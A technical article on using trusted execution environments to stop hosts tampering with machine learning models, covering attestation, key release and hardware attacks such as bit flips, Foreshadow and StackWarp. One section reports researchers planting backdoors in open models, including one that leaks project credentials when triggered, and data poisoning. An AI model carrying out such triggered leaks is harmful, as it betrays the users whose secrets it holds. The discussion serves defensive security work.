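# Trusted execution environments as a defence against tampering with machine learning models: what they guarantee and what they cost

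## What it means to tamper with a model, and what an enclave is

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer where a program can run while the hardware stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program or its data. A mobile-phone industry standard set out the idea in 2006. The best-known version for ordinary computers is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015. Intel calls the region that SGX protects an enclave. Microsoft, Amazon and Google now rent out machines with TEEs as "confidential computing".

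A trained machine learning model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an answer. It often runs on somebody else's machine, such as a rented cloud server. Whoever controls that machine can normally change the weights or the program, and the person who receives the answer usually cannot tell from the answer that this has happened. An enclave might prevent such changes. Whether it is worth using for a model depends on whether it really does prevent them and how much it slows the model down.

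### Integrity and secrecy

To tamper with a model is to change its weights, code or computation without the consent of the people who rely on it. A model has integrity when all three are as intended. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person can read the weights or the user's data. The survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) classifies attacks by which of these two properties they violate. A host that runs a model correctly but copies everything it can read violates confidentiality but not integrity. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) by three properties: data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity.

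A system can protect a model's integrity without its confidentiality, or the reverse. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama 2, so they aren't secret, but a customer who pays for answers from that model still wants the server to run it unaltered. Some hardware has protected only confidentiality. Mo and colleagues' table lists SEV (2016), AMD's first technology for encrypting the memory of virtual machines, in that category. AMD added memory integrity protection in 2020, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a review of TEE designs. Research on enclaves for machine learning has also leaned towards confidentiality. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, by Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), reviews more than 140 works with a focus on confidentiality. A system from that literature may hide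 a model well but do little to show that nobody changed it.

In AI safety, "tamper-resistant" also describes open-weight models that some researchers train to make it hard for anyone who downloads one to remove its safeguards by further training. That attacker owns a copy of the model and can do anything to it, whereas an enclave defends against an attacker who controls the machine running someone else's copy. The defences against these two attackers have almost nothing in common.

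### Where a model can change

The most obvious way to tamper with a model is through its stored file, which anyone with permission to write to the disk can swap for a smaller and cheaper model, or for one trained to have a hidden behaviour. The software that loads the file often converts the weights to a more compact number format before putting them in memory, and a modified loader can alter them after the file has passed every check. The weights may then stay in memory for weeks, and an ordinary operating system can write to any part of that memory.

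An attacker can do just as much through the running code, which can be made to skip part of the calculation or add an instruction to the user's prompt while every weight stays correct. Mo and colleagues mention earlier work that lowered a model's accuracy just by interfering with the order in which the computer scheduled the program's threads. Large models also do most of their arithmetic on an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and receives data over a connection that the host controls. The host can also replace the model's answer on its way to the user, and protecting the file and the memory does not prevent this.

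Two well-known attacks fall outside this list. Poisoned training data can give a model bad behaviour before anyone deploys it, and an enclave will run that model unaltered, just as it would a good one. An adversarial input, such as an image with carefully chosen noise, can fool a model that is working exactly as built. Mo and colleagues count both as attacks on integrity in a broad sense.

### One bit can be enough

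Computers commonly store a weight as a 16-bit number. One bit gives the sign, a few bits (the exponent) give the scale, and the rest give the digits. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of the value 0.5, which becomes about 0.5005 if the lowest digit bit is flipped and 32,768 if the top exponent bit is flipped.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced such a flip on real hardware. They used Rowhammer, in which very rapid access to one row of a memory chip drains charge from the neighbouring row until a bit there changes. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, one flipped exponent bit cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.02%. That was the worst result in 50 attempts, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. Flips in digit bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

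Changing a single bit can ruin a language model's accuracy, even though the model has billions of weights. Guo and colleagues searched for the most harmful single-bit changes that would keep the altered weight within the normal range for its layer, so that a simple check for absurd values would miss it. In Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights, one such change cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, from 77% to zero. They found 40 bits that could each push the model's score on their sample of 100 questions below the 25% expected from guessing. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

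Some models are less fragile than others. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models by flipping bits in software. One selection method picked 64 bits in Mistral-7B, and 62 of them, each flipped alone, cut accuracy by at least half. The 64 bits it picked in Gemma-2-2B did almost no damage, though another method found three bits in that model that were just as harmful. Random errors do less damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that flipping about three bits in every ten thousand in the small model OPT-125M caused collapse in only 26 of 500 trials.

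The harm from flipping a bit depends mostly on which bit is flipped, and an attacker can choose the bits for an open model on their own hardware. Wang and colleagues selected bits in public language models, then flipped the same positions in image-and-text models built on top of them, without a new search. Many of the flips still worked, and keeping the deployed copy secret would not have prevented them.

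The usual remedy for stray bit flips is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair a single error in a block and detect a double one. NVIDIA recommends it against Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, switched it on in an A6000 and still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. They also observed triple errors, which the code can change to a wrong value without reporting an error. However, the affected cards use GDDR6 memory, and according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers found no flips on the high-bandwidth memory that data-centre GPUs use.

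All of these attackers tried to make the model collapse, which an operator would probably notice within minutes. A subtler change, such as making the model answer one kind of question wrongly, may require more skill and more altered bits. But the experiments show that a little tampering can break even a model with billions of weights.

### The root adversary and the physical adversary

The Rowhammer attacker is an ordinary user who shares a GPU with the victim and cannot write to the victim's memory directly. Enclaves have to withstand far more powerful attackers.

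A root adversary controls all the software on the machine outside the TEE, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. A cloud provider's administrator has this control, as does an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. They can read and rewrite the memory of any ordinary program, so they can change a model's weights directly. They can also change the program's files, pause it or feed it false network traffic. TEEs don't guarantee protection against an adversary who switches the machine off, and the Confidential Computing Consortium places attacks on availability outside its scope.

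A physical adversary, such as the owner of a data centre, can do all of this and can also open the case. They can attach devices to the machine, swap its memory modules, and watch or alter the signals between processor and memory.

Sources disagree on whether TEEs are supposed to stop this second person. The Consortium counts "basic" physical attacks as in scope, including monitoring a memory bus and plugging a hostile device into an existing port, and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip itself. It concedes that vendors differ, especially over the replay of old data. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that hardware makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. A buyer who has read only the Consortium's definition could therefore expect more protection than the chip maker has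 promised. ANSSI also judges the technology insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, but still recommends it as an extra layer of defence.

### Some terms from cryptography

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different file with that hash. A hash exposes a changed model only if the attacker can't replace the hash too, and someone who can replace the model file can often replace a hash stored next to it.

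A message authentication code is a tag that depends on both the data and a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot make a valid tag for altered data. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, but it does not by itself prevent changes. An attacker can overwrite encrypted data without being able to read it, and the computer will decrypt the result to a different value and continue with it.

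Old data can still carry valid tags. If the host saves a copy of a model's memory, tags included, and restores it after the owner has installed a corrected version, every tag matches and the old model runs again. Freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value the program wrote, rules this out.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) and ordinary software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A bug in any part of it can undo the whole defence, so a smaller base is generally better. With any TEE, the base also includes the chip maker, which controls the keys that the hardware's security depends on.

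### The TEE family

SGX has the narrowest boundary. It protects part of a single program, and Duy and colleagues describe its trusted computing base as just the processor and the code inside the enclave. The enclave's memory sits in a reserved area, the enclave page cache, which was at most 128 megabytes on early chips and can reach 512 gigabytes on recent servers. The narrow boundary makes programming awkward, because a developer has to split an application into a trusted and an untrusted part. Some tools load a whole application into an enclave unchanged, but ANSSI points out that this loses the small trusted computing base that made the design attractive.

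Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Existing software runs in one without changes, which explains much of the move towards them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, treats the remaining differences between such designs as mostly matters of naming and firmware detail. With these designs, the user has to trust a complete guest operating system as well as the processor. The user often has to trust the cloud provider's firmware too, because ANSSI notes that providers commonly insert their own start-up firmware into the protected machine, where the customer cannot control it. Arm has a comparable design, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but production clouds did not yet offer it in early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*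 (2026).

TrustZone, also from Arm, is older and far more common, mainly in phones and small devices. It divides the processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world", and everything in the secure world, including a small operating system kernel, belongs to the trusted computing base. ANSSI excludes TrustZone from its analysis because, on its own, it lacks remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that lets a remote party check what is running. TrustZone is therefore much less useful to a remote customer than to a phone maker guarding a model on its own devices.

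None of these processor features covers the GPU, where most of a large model's computation runs. Confidential GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 extend the protected area to include it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the hardware isolates the GPU's memory and registers, and how the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other. The user then has to trust NVIDIA's hardware and firmware as well as the processor's.

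Intel dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors with the 11th generation in 2021 but continues to develop it for Xeon server chips. ANSSI describes the same move to servers among makers of confidential computing hardware in general. An SGX enclave therefore cannot be used to protect a model on a customer's new Intel laptop. Most people who can use one are renting a server in a building that somebody else owns.

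## How an enclave shows which model it is running

A customer who rents a server cannot rely on its operating system to report which model is running, because the provider controls what the operating system reports. SGX relies on the processor instead. As the host loads a program into an enclave, the processor computes a hash of the program, called the measurement. In a process called remote attestation, the customer can later obtain a signed statement containing the measurement and compare it with the value they expected.

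The measurement identifies the program, but usually not the model, because the program reads the weights from disk after it has started. A customer who checks only the measurement knows which inference program is running, but the host may have given it any weights. The developer has to make the program check the weights, and how much the customer learns depends on how that check works.

### Loading and measuring the program

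Costan and Devadas describe the original design in *Intel SGX Explained*. The untrusted operating system loads the enclave, but only through special processor instructions. It asks the processor to create an empty enclave of a stated size and then to copy in the program, one 4-kilobyte page at a time. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, its address in the enclave and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. Another instruction adds the page's contents to the hash, 256 bytes at a time. A final instruction completes the hash and marks the enclave as ready to run. After that, the operating system cannot load any more pages this way.

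The hash includes the address of each piece as well as its contents. Without the address, a malicious host could swap two pages, say one that reports an error and one that discloses a secret. The program would then disclose the secret whenever something went wrong, and the measurement would still match.

A developer can mistakenly leave a page's contents out of the measurement. The instruction that adds a page hashes only its address and permissions. If nobody runs the second instruction, which hashes the contents, the host can fill the page with anything without changing the measurement. Costan and Devadas suspect that Intel split the work in two because hashing a whole page in one instruction would have occupied the processor for too long. The measurement also omits some settings, including a debug flag that lets outside software read and change most of the enclave's memory. The signed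 statement lists these settings separately, and a customer who forgets to check the debug flag may accept an enclave with no protection.

In principle, a developer could include the weights in the measured pages, and the measurement would then identify the model. But the operating system can read every page it loads, so the weights could not be secret. A model with 14 billion 16-bit weights takes up 28 gigabytes, and measuring it would take about 109 million hashing instructions. Each new version would also have a new measurement. Loading the weights after launch avoids these problems.

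### Keeping the operating system out

After an enclave starts, the operating system still schedules it and allocates its memory, but cannot write to that memory. The processor rejects every access to the reserved area from outside an enclave, including access by the operating system, the hypervisor or an attached device. On the processors that Costan and Devadas studied, a forbidden write had no effect and a forbidden read returned all bits as ones.

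The operating system also keeps the tables that translate a program's addresses into physical locations, so it could try to send the enclave to the wrong page. The processor checks each translation against its own record of the page's owner, address and permissions, and blocks the access if they disagree. Outside programs can enter the enclave only at points its author chose, which prevents them from jumping past a security check. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's working state inside the enclave and clears its registers before the operating system takes over.

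If the reserved area fills up, the operating system can move enclave pages to ordinary memory. The processor first encrypts the page, attaches an authentication tag and stores a one-time number for that copy in protected memory. When the page comes back, the processor checks the tag against the number, so it rejects both altered pages and old copies. It protects weights inside the enclave in the same way as code.

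### Sealing

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when the machine restarts. To keep data such as fine-tuned weights, it has to store an encrypted copy on the host's disk, which is called sealing. In SGX, the processor derives the encryption key from a secret in its own circuitry and from the enclave's identity, so the same enclave on the same machine gets the same key after a restart.

The enclave can tie the key to its exact measurement, so that only an identical program can open the data, or to its author's signing key, so that later versions can open it too. In the second case, the processor compares security version numbers and does not give an older version the key to data that a newer one sealed. This stops a host from using an old, buggy enclave to read the data.

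Sealing does not guarantee freshness, because an older sealed file still decrypts correctly if the host hands it back.

### From a local report to a signed quote

To attest itself, an enclave first gets a local report from the processor. The report contains the enclave's measurement, its author's identity, its version and its settings, plus 64 bytes that the enclave can fill with any data. The report also carries an authentication tag that only one other enclave on the same machine can check.

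That other enclave is the Quoting Enclave, which Intel supplies. According to Intel, it checks the report and signs it with the attestation key, producing a quote that anyone can verify. Costan and Devadas explain that Intel put the signing in an enclave because the original signature method was too complex to build into the processor's circuits.

The customer still needs a reason to trust the attestation key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of keys that provides one. Intel puts a root key in each processor during manufacture and keeps a copy. The processor derives a certification key from the root key. Intel can derive the same key from its copy and publishes a certificate for it. The Quoting Enclave creates the attestation key, and another Intel enclave uses the certification key to certify it. A server with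 several processors first generates a shared set of keys on site and registers them with Intel.

A verifier can download most of what it needs from Intel's certification service: the certificate, a list of revoked certificates, the expected identity of the Quoting Enclave, and information for judging whether the processor has its security updates. Older accounts of SGX, including Costan and Devadas's, describe a different signature system that hid which processor had signed. Intel shut down the service for that older system on April 2, 2025, and now supports only signatures that use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA).

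### Binding the weights to the enclave

The simplest way to bind a model to an enclave is to write the hash of the weight file into the program. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the two hashes differ. The processor's measurement of the program includes the expected hash, so a host that changes the hash to match other weights also changes the measurement.

Gramine, a software layer that runs ordinary applications inside SGX, lets a developer do this without changing the program. Each application has a manifest, a text file that specifies its environment and resources, according to Gramine's *Manifest syntax*. When Gramine was still called Graphene, its signing tool hashed every file on a "trusted" list and wrote the hashes into the manifest. If the host replaced a file, the hash check failed. The manifest has to be part of the measurement too, or the host could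 edit the hash along with the file.

A program with a fixed hash needs a new measurement for every model. A more flexible program can load any weights, hash them and put the hash in the 64 free bytes of its report. The customer then reads the model's identity from the quote, and one program can serve many models.

When the weights are secret, the owner can encrypt them and release the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation. Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial* runs an ordinary PyTorch model this way, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the same principle to confidential virtual machines with GPUs. A server called a key broker checks the attestation and releases the key. If the encryption includes an authentication tag for the data, as Gramine's does, the enclave detects any change the host makes to the file.

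The confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an attempt to standardise key release, as a developer preview in September 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the model's builder signs a set of conditions that the receiving machine must meet. When the machine starts, the protected program requests a single-use challenge from the broker. The processor's attestation, along with the GPU's if the builder requires it, ties this challenge to the program's measurement and a fresh encryption key. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether any have been revoked, and whether the evidence is recent. If everything passes, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open.

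OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration tests much less, because it runs both the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks cover the logic of the protocol but not the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so passing them does not show that the machine a developer plans to use is genuine.

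Key release mainly assures the model's owner. An OPAQUE executive told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer". Someone who only receives answers needs further assurance, because a dishonest host could set up its own broker, encrypt different weights with its own key and give that key to a genuine enclave. To prevent this, the measured program must either specify the only broker it will accept or report the hash of the weights it loaded.

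### An example from weight file to answer

Suppose a hospital wants to use an open model to summarise medical letters on a rented SGX server, with all the computation on the processor. The model's publisher has signed it using the Open Source Security Foundation's format (OpenSSF, 2025). This format lists a hash for every file, including configuration files and the tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbers), and one signature covers the whole list. The hospital downloads the model, checks the signature and writes the hashes into its inference program. It then calculates, on its own computer, the measurement that this program should have.

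The provider loads the program into an enclave. The program copies the model files from the host's disk into enclave memory, hashes the copies and compares the hashes with its list. It has to hash the copies because if it hashed the files on the disk and then read them again, the host could swap them between the two reads.

Next, the enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. The hospital sends a random number. The enclave puts a hash of this number and its public keys into the 64 free bytes of its report, and the Quoting Enclave turns the report into a quote. The hospital checks that the certificates lead back to Intel, that nobody has revoked them, that the processor has its security updates and that the debug flag is off. It also checks the measurement, and it checks its own random number to confirm that the quote is new.

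The hospital now knows that the public key belongs to a program that will run only the listed files. The hospital encrypts a letter and a request number for the enclave. The enclave returns an encrypted summary with the request number and a hash of the letter, and signs all of it. The hospital checks the signature. It can use the same key for the next letter without asking for another quote.

Commercial services already work this way. 0G (2026), a company that runs models on a network of independently owned machines, says that each of its providers creates a signing key inside a confidential virtual machine and signs every answer with it. By itself, the signature shows only that someone with the key signed the answer, although 0G describes it as proof that nobody tampered with the execution.

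### The argument in five premises

To get from a valid signature to the intended model, the hospital has to rely on an argument like this one:

1. Software outside the enclave cannot write to the enclave.
2. Nobody can alter the enclave's data unnoticed while it is in memory chips outside the processor.
3. The weights that the enclave loaded are the intended ones.
4. Only genuine hardware holds an attestation key.
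5. Everything that determines the output runs inside the protected boundary.

Therefore, the intended model produced this output.

The check at loading time supports premise 3, but it happens only once. If either of the first two premises is false, the host can load the right weights and change them afterwards. Costan and Devadas thought the original SGX had too many gaps for a careful developer to rely on it for work on somebody else's machine. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel's version for large servers does not detect when someone with hardware access alters memory outside the processor or replays its old contents, so premise 2 is false on those servers if the attacker has that access.

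A failure of premise 4 would be worse, because the attacker would not have to break into the enclave. With an attestation key, they could run any model on an ordinary computer and sign a quote that falsely describes it as the expected model running in an enclave. Researchers have extracted such keys from real processors, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. Intel's copies of the root keys are another risk, since anyone who obtained one could certify a false attestation key. The premise also requires signatures that nobody can forge. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms, so nobody can infer from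 it whether attestation is affected.

Premise 5 covers more than the arithmetic, because a language model's answer also depends on the tokenizer, any standing instructions the operator adds to the prompt, and settings such as how much randomness to allow. In the hospital's case, the list of hashes includes the tokenizer. But if the program read its standing instructions from an unmeasured file, the host could use that file to tell the model to leave out drug allergies. Large models also usually need a GPU, which an SGX enclave's quote does not cover.

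### An old model with a valid signature

Suppose the publisher finds that version 1 of the model gives wrong drug doses and releases version 2. The host wants to keep running version 1, perhaps because it is cheaper. Version 1 is authentic and its signature is still valid.

If the hospital's program accepts anything the publisher has signed, it will load version 1. A program with version 2's hashes written into it will reject version 1. However, the host may still have the hospital's previous program, which expects version 1. The host can run that program in a genuine enclave and get a genuine quote with the old measurement. The hospital is protected from this only if it has stopped accepting that measurement.

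A verifier that accepts every program from a trusted author must also require a minimum version number. SGX provides a version number, but Costan and Devadas advise developers to raise it only for security fixes, because older versions cannot open data sealed under a higher number. A developer who follows that advice has to decide whether correcting a model that gives wrong drug doses counts as a security fix. If the number stays the same, the verifier cannot use it to distinguish the corrected version from the old one.

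The host can roll back a model to an older version even if the file is encrypted. Gramine detects when the host changes an encrypted file or swaps it for a different one. While a file is open, Gramine also keeps a hash of its current state inside the enclave and rejects older data. After the file is closed, however, Gramine will accept an old version with the same name. The enclave cannot keep its own record of the latest version, because it would have to seal that record and leave it on the same disk, where the host could roll it back too. Somebody outside the machine has to keep track of the latest version. A key broker can do this if each version of the model has a different key and the broker stops releasing the old ones.

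### A model poisoned before signing

The intended weights may already be compromised. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the model was used as a coding assistant and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. An attacker may not need access to the weights. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, cites research in which about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to compromise language models.

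If the publisher signs such a model, every step of the hospital's procedure succeeds and the enclave protects the backdoor from interference. The five premises and the conclusion can all be true, because the conclusion is only about which model produced the output, not whether the model is safe or the output is correct.

Google (2025) introduced a model-signing library, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and says that signatures let users verify that they have exactly the model its developers created. The developers may not know everything that went into it, however. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out that publishers rarely tie their claims about training data, source code or security scans cryptographically to the model files. They propose a gate that would check such evidence before an organisation admits a model to training or deployment. This would make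 it harder to lie about where a model came from, but a dataset could be recorded truthfully and still be poisoned.

Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security, advise users to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. They argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show what a file is. A hash cannot show how a model behaves, so a hospital needs to test the model as well as check its hash. The tests should use the same file that the enclave will load, because compressing the weights afterwards produces a different model. Help Net Security reports that compression can weaken a model's built-in safeguards while its performance on ordinary tasks stays the same. Sharif therefore includes separate signatures for compressed weights. Another option is to compress the weights inside the enclave, with measured code.

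### A host that controls the network

Every message between the hospital and the enclave passes through the host, so the host could start a genuine enclave, obtain a genuine quote and then answer the hospital's requests with some other model. The key in the quote prevents this, because the host cannot use it to sign the other model's answers. A service is open to this attack if it sends customers a quote but doesn't connect it to the key that signs the answers.

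The host can also forward requests to a different machine that runs the same enclave program. The hospital still gets an answer from the right model, but the quote does not include that machine's location. If memory protection depends on nobody opening the case, as it does on large SGX servers, the hospital may be relying on the physical security of a building it does not know about.

A host that cannot read or change the messages may still deliver them in the wrong order or more than once. It could attach the summary of one patient's letter to another patient's request, which is why the enclave signs a hash of the letter. Repeated delivery is a subtler problem, because most language models choose their words partly at random and can produce different summaries of the same letter. The host could submit one request ten times, collect ten valid answers and pass on the one it preferred. It couldn't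 read the answers, but it could probably see their lengths and choose on that basis.

The enclave can prevent this by rejecting any request number that it has already answered. It loses those numbers when it restarts, so it should also create new keys each time it starts and never seal them. The restarted enclave then cannot decrypt requests that the hospital encrypted for the previous one.

The host can still drop a request, or withhold an answer and blame the network. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from the scope of its design. The hospital will notice that a summary is missing, but it can't tell whether the enclave received the letter.

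## Attacks that need only root access

The hospital's conclusion assumes that outside software cannot write to the enclave and that only genuine hardware holds an attestation key. An attacker might break either assumption with software alone, and researchers have found ways around both. Most of these methods exploited shortcuts that processors take to run faster, or mistakes in the firmware that guards the signing keys.

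SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are separate designs, and an attack on one usually does not work on the others. A flaw in an AMD server chip is not evidence that an Intel enclave is unsafe, or vice versa.

### Reading secrets

A modern processor often starts executing an instruction before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to run it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but traces of it can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can detect those traces by timing later memory accesses. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used this effect to read the entire memory of SGX enclaves. The attack works even if the enclave has no bugs and is not running. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected every Core processor with SGX in the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations.

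Foreshadow does not let an attacker write to an enclave. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019), a later article by the same researchers, acknowledges that they could not break the integrity of enclave data directly. However, the secrets they could read included keys. With a stolen sealing key, they could decrypt an enclave's stored data, change it and seal it again with a valid authentication tag. If that data included a model's fine-tuned weights, the enclave would load the attacker's version after its next restart without detecting the change.

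They also extracted the attestation key from Intel's Quoting Enclave and signed false quotes with it. A remote party accepted these as proof of a genuine enclave, although the code was running outside SGX under the researchers' control.

Some attacks leak data without changing the model. *TDXRay* (2026) describes one against confidential virtual machines under Intel TDX. The host cannot read the guest's memory, but it can work out which parts of that memory the guest is using. When a language model's tokenizer looks up the pieces of a prompt in its table, the pattern of lookups depends on the text. The researchers reliably recovered prompts from a single recording. If the hospital used such a machine, it could get a correct summary from the right model while the provider read the letter. The researchers also recovered an encryption key from a program whose memory accesses depended on the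 key, so this type of leak can also threaten integrity if the key protects something important.

### How a stolen key hides an altered model

With a stolen SGX attestation key, the hospital's provider could run an altered model outside any enclave and still pass every check the hospital makes. The provider would forge a report with the expected measurement, add a hash of the hospital's random number and the provider's own public keys, and sign it with the stolen key.

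The hospital would then encrypt the letter with the provider's key, so the provider could read it and choose which model answers it. The list of file hashes in the hospital's program would not help, because that program would never run.

A provider could deceive a model's owner in the same way. If the owner's key broker accepts the false quote, it will release the key that decrypts the weights, and the provider can then copy or alter them.

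The stolen key can come from a machine other than the provider's own server. SGX's original signature system hid which processor had signed a quote, and Van Bulck and colleagues warned that a single leaked key could therefore sign quotes for any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it.

### Disturbing the calculation

A processor running at a given speed makes errors if its voltage is too low. Intel once let software with root privileges adjust the voltage. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) showed that lowering it while an SGX enclave was computing caused predictable errors. SGX's memory encryption and authentication could not prevent this, because the errors happened inside the processor, before the results reached memory.

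The researchers used the errors to recover cryptographic keys and to create memory-safety faults in bug-free enclave code. They did not attack a model, but undervolting can corrupt the results of multiplications, which make up most of a model's computation. A similar attack could therefore plausibly change a model's answer without changing the weights in memory. Making the model produce nonsense would probably be much easier than making it produce a particular wrong answer.

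Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues reversed the idea behind Foreshadow in *LVI* (load value injection, 2020). The attacker feeds chosen values into the work that the processor does ahead of its checks, and the enclave briefly computes with them before the processor discards the results. The final results remain correct, so the attack does not directly change a model's answer. But the attacker can use the discarded computation to make the enclave leave traces of its secrets in the cache, and a leaked key can lead to the failures described above.

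To defend against load value injection, developers had to recompile enclave code with extra instructions that make the processor wait. AnandTech's *Load Value Injection* reported the researchers' estimate that a full defence might slow SGX code by a factor of 2 to 19. Intel then built a fix into newer processors. *Repurposing Segmentation as a Practical LVI-NULL Mitigation in SGX* found that one variant still worked on them, and proposed a defence with an overhead of less than 10% in the worst case. Any measurement of how much an enclave slows a model down therefore depends partly on which of these defences were in use.

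### Taking over an AMD virtual machine

The clearest recent failures of the first premise are on AMD's SEV-SNP. StackWarp, made public on January 15, 2026, lets a malicious host change what a confidential virtual machine does while it is running.

Programs store data in an area of memory called the stack, including where to resume after finishing a subtask. The processor tracks the top of the stack with a number called the stack pointer, and AMD's processors have a circuit that updates this number quickly. With simultaneous multithreading, two threads share one processor core, so the host can run its own code on one while the protected guest uses the other. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) showed that the host could shift the guest's stack pointer by a chosen amount by switching this circuit off and on from its own thread. The guest then returned to the wrong place in its program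 or used the wrong stored value. The host did not need to read the guest's memory or run code inside the guest.

Researchers demonstrated four complete attacks on SEV-SNP guests running on fully patched Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. They recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature, logged in through OpenSSH without the password, gained administrator rights through `sudo`, and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. None of the attacks involved a machine learning model, but code running in the guest's kernel can rewrite model weights held by any ordinary program there. The attestation report would still look right, because it describes the virtual machine as it was at launch.

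The researchers told AMD about the flaw in March 2025, and AMD released fixes to computer makers between June and December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected and the older 7001 and 7002 series as unaffected. Zhang and colleagues, however, found the flaw in every generation of Zen processor from 1 to 5 and marked a 7002-series chip as exploitable. The two accounts probably differ because the older chips support only earlier versions of SEV and AMD's notice concerns SEV-SNP. Operators who cannot install the fix can turn off multithreading.

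AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or "low". The scoring system gives a lower rating to attacks that need administrator privileges, but a confidential virtual machine is designed to withstand attackers who have them. AMD also scored the effect on confidentiality as none, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the attack recovered a private key.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The host misdirects memory traffic while the machine starts up, before the protections are fully in place. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that this gives the host full read and write access to the guest's memory and lets it forge attestation reports. With that access, a host could edit a model's weights directly.

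### Updates and version numbers

Chip makers say they can repair most of these flaws. Many of the repairs are in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor that a manufacturer can update after sale. A hostile host might not install an update, so the processor includes the security version numbers of its firmware and microcode in its attestation. The customer can refuse any machine below a minimum version.

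After *Plundervolt*, Intel disabled the software control over voltage and changed attestation so that customers could check that it was disabled. AMD's notice on StackWarp gives the minimum safe microcode version for most of the affected chips, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum firmware version that protects against Fabricked. Customers who check for these fixes can respond to a known flaw by rejecting unpatched machines rather than giving up on TEEs.

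Updates can arrive slowly. Some require new start-up firmware from the motherboard maker, which may take months, and the operator then has to install it and restart the machine. A service may lose many of its users if it rejects every unpatched machine, but accepting those machines leaves its secrets exposed. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues) examines two real products that relied on SGX, the SECRET blockchain network and the video player PowerDVD, and concludes that both vendors fell short.

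The whole approach also requires that a machine cannot lie about its version.

### Forged proof of an update on AMD Milan

AMD had already encountered this problem in the versions of SEV before SEV-SNP, where each chip signed attestations with one permanent key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key and then forge attestations for any firmware version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same.

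For SEV-SNP, AMD tied the signing key to the firmware version. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed, and hashes it repeatedly to produce the secret for a given version, with more hashes for lower versions. In simplified form, the chip hashes the seed 250 times for version 5 and 249 times for version 6. Someone who steals the version 6 secret can hash it once more to get the version 5 secret, but getting the version 6 secret from the version 5 one would require reversing a hash. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore cannot sign as new firmware, provided that the root seed stays hidden.

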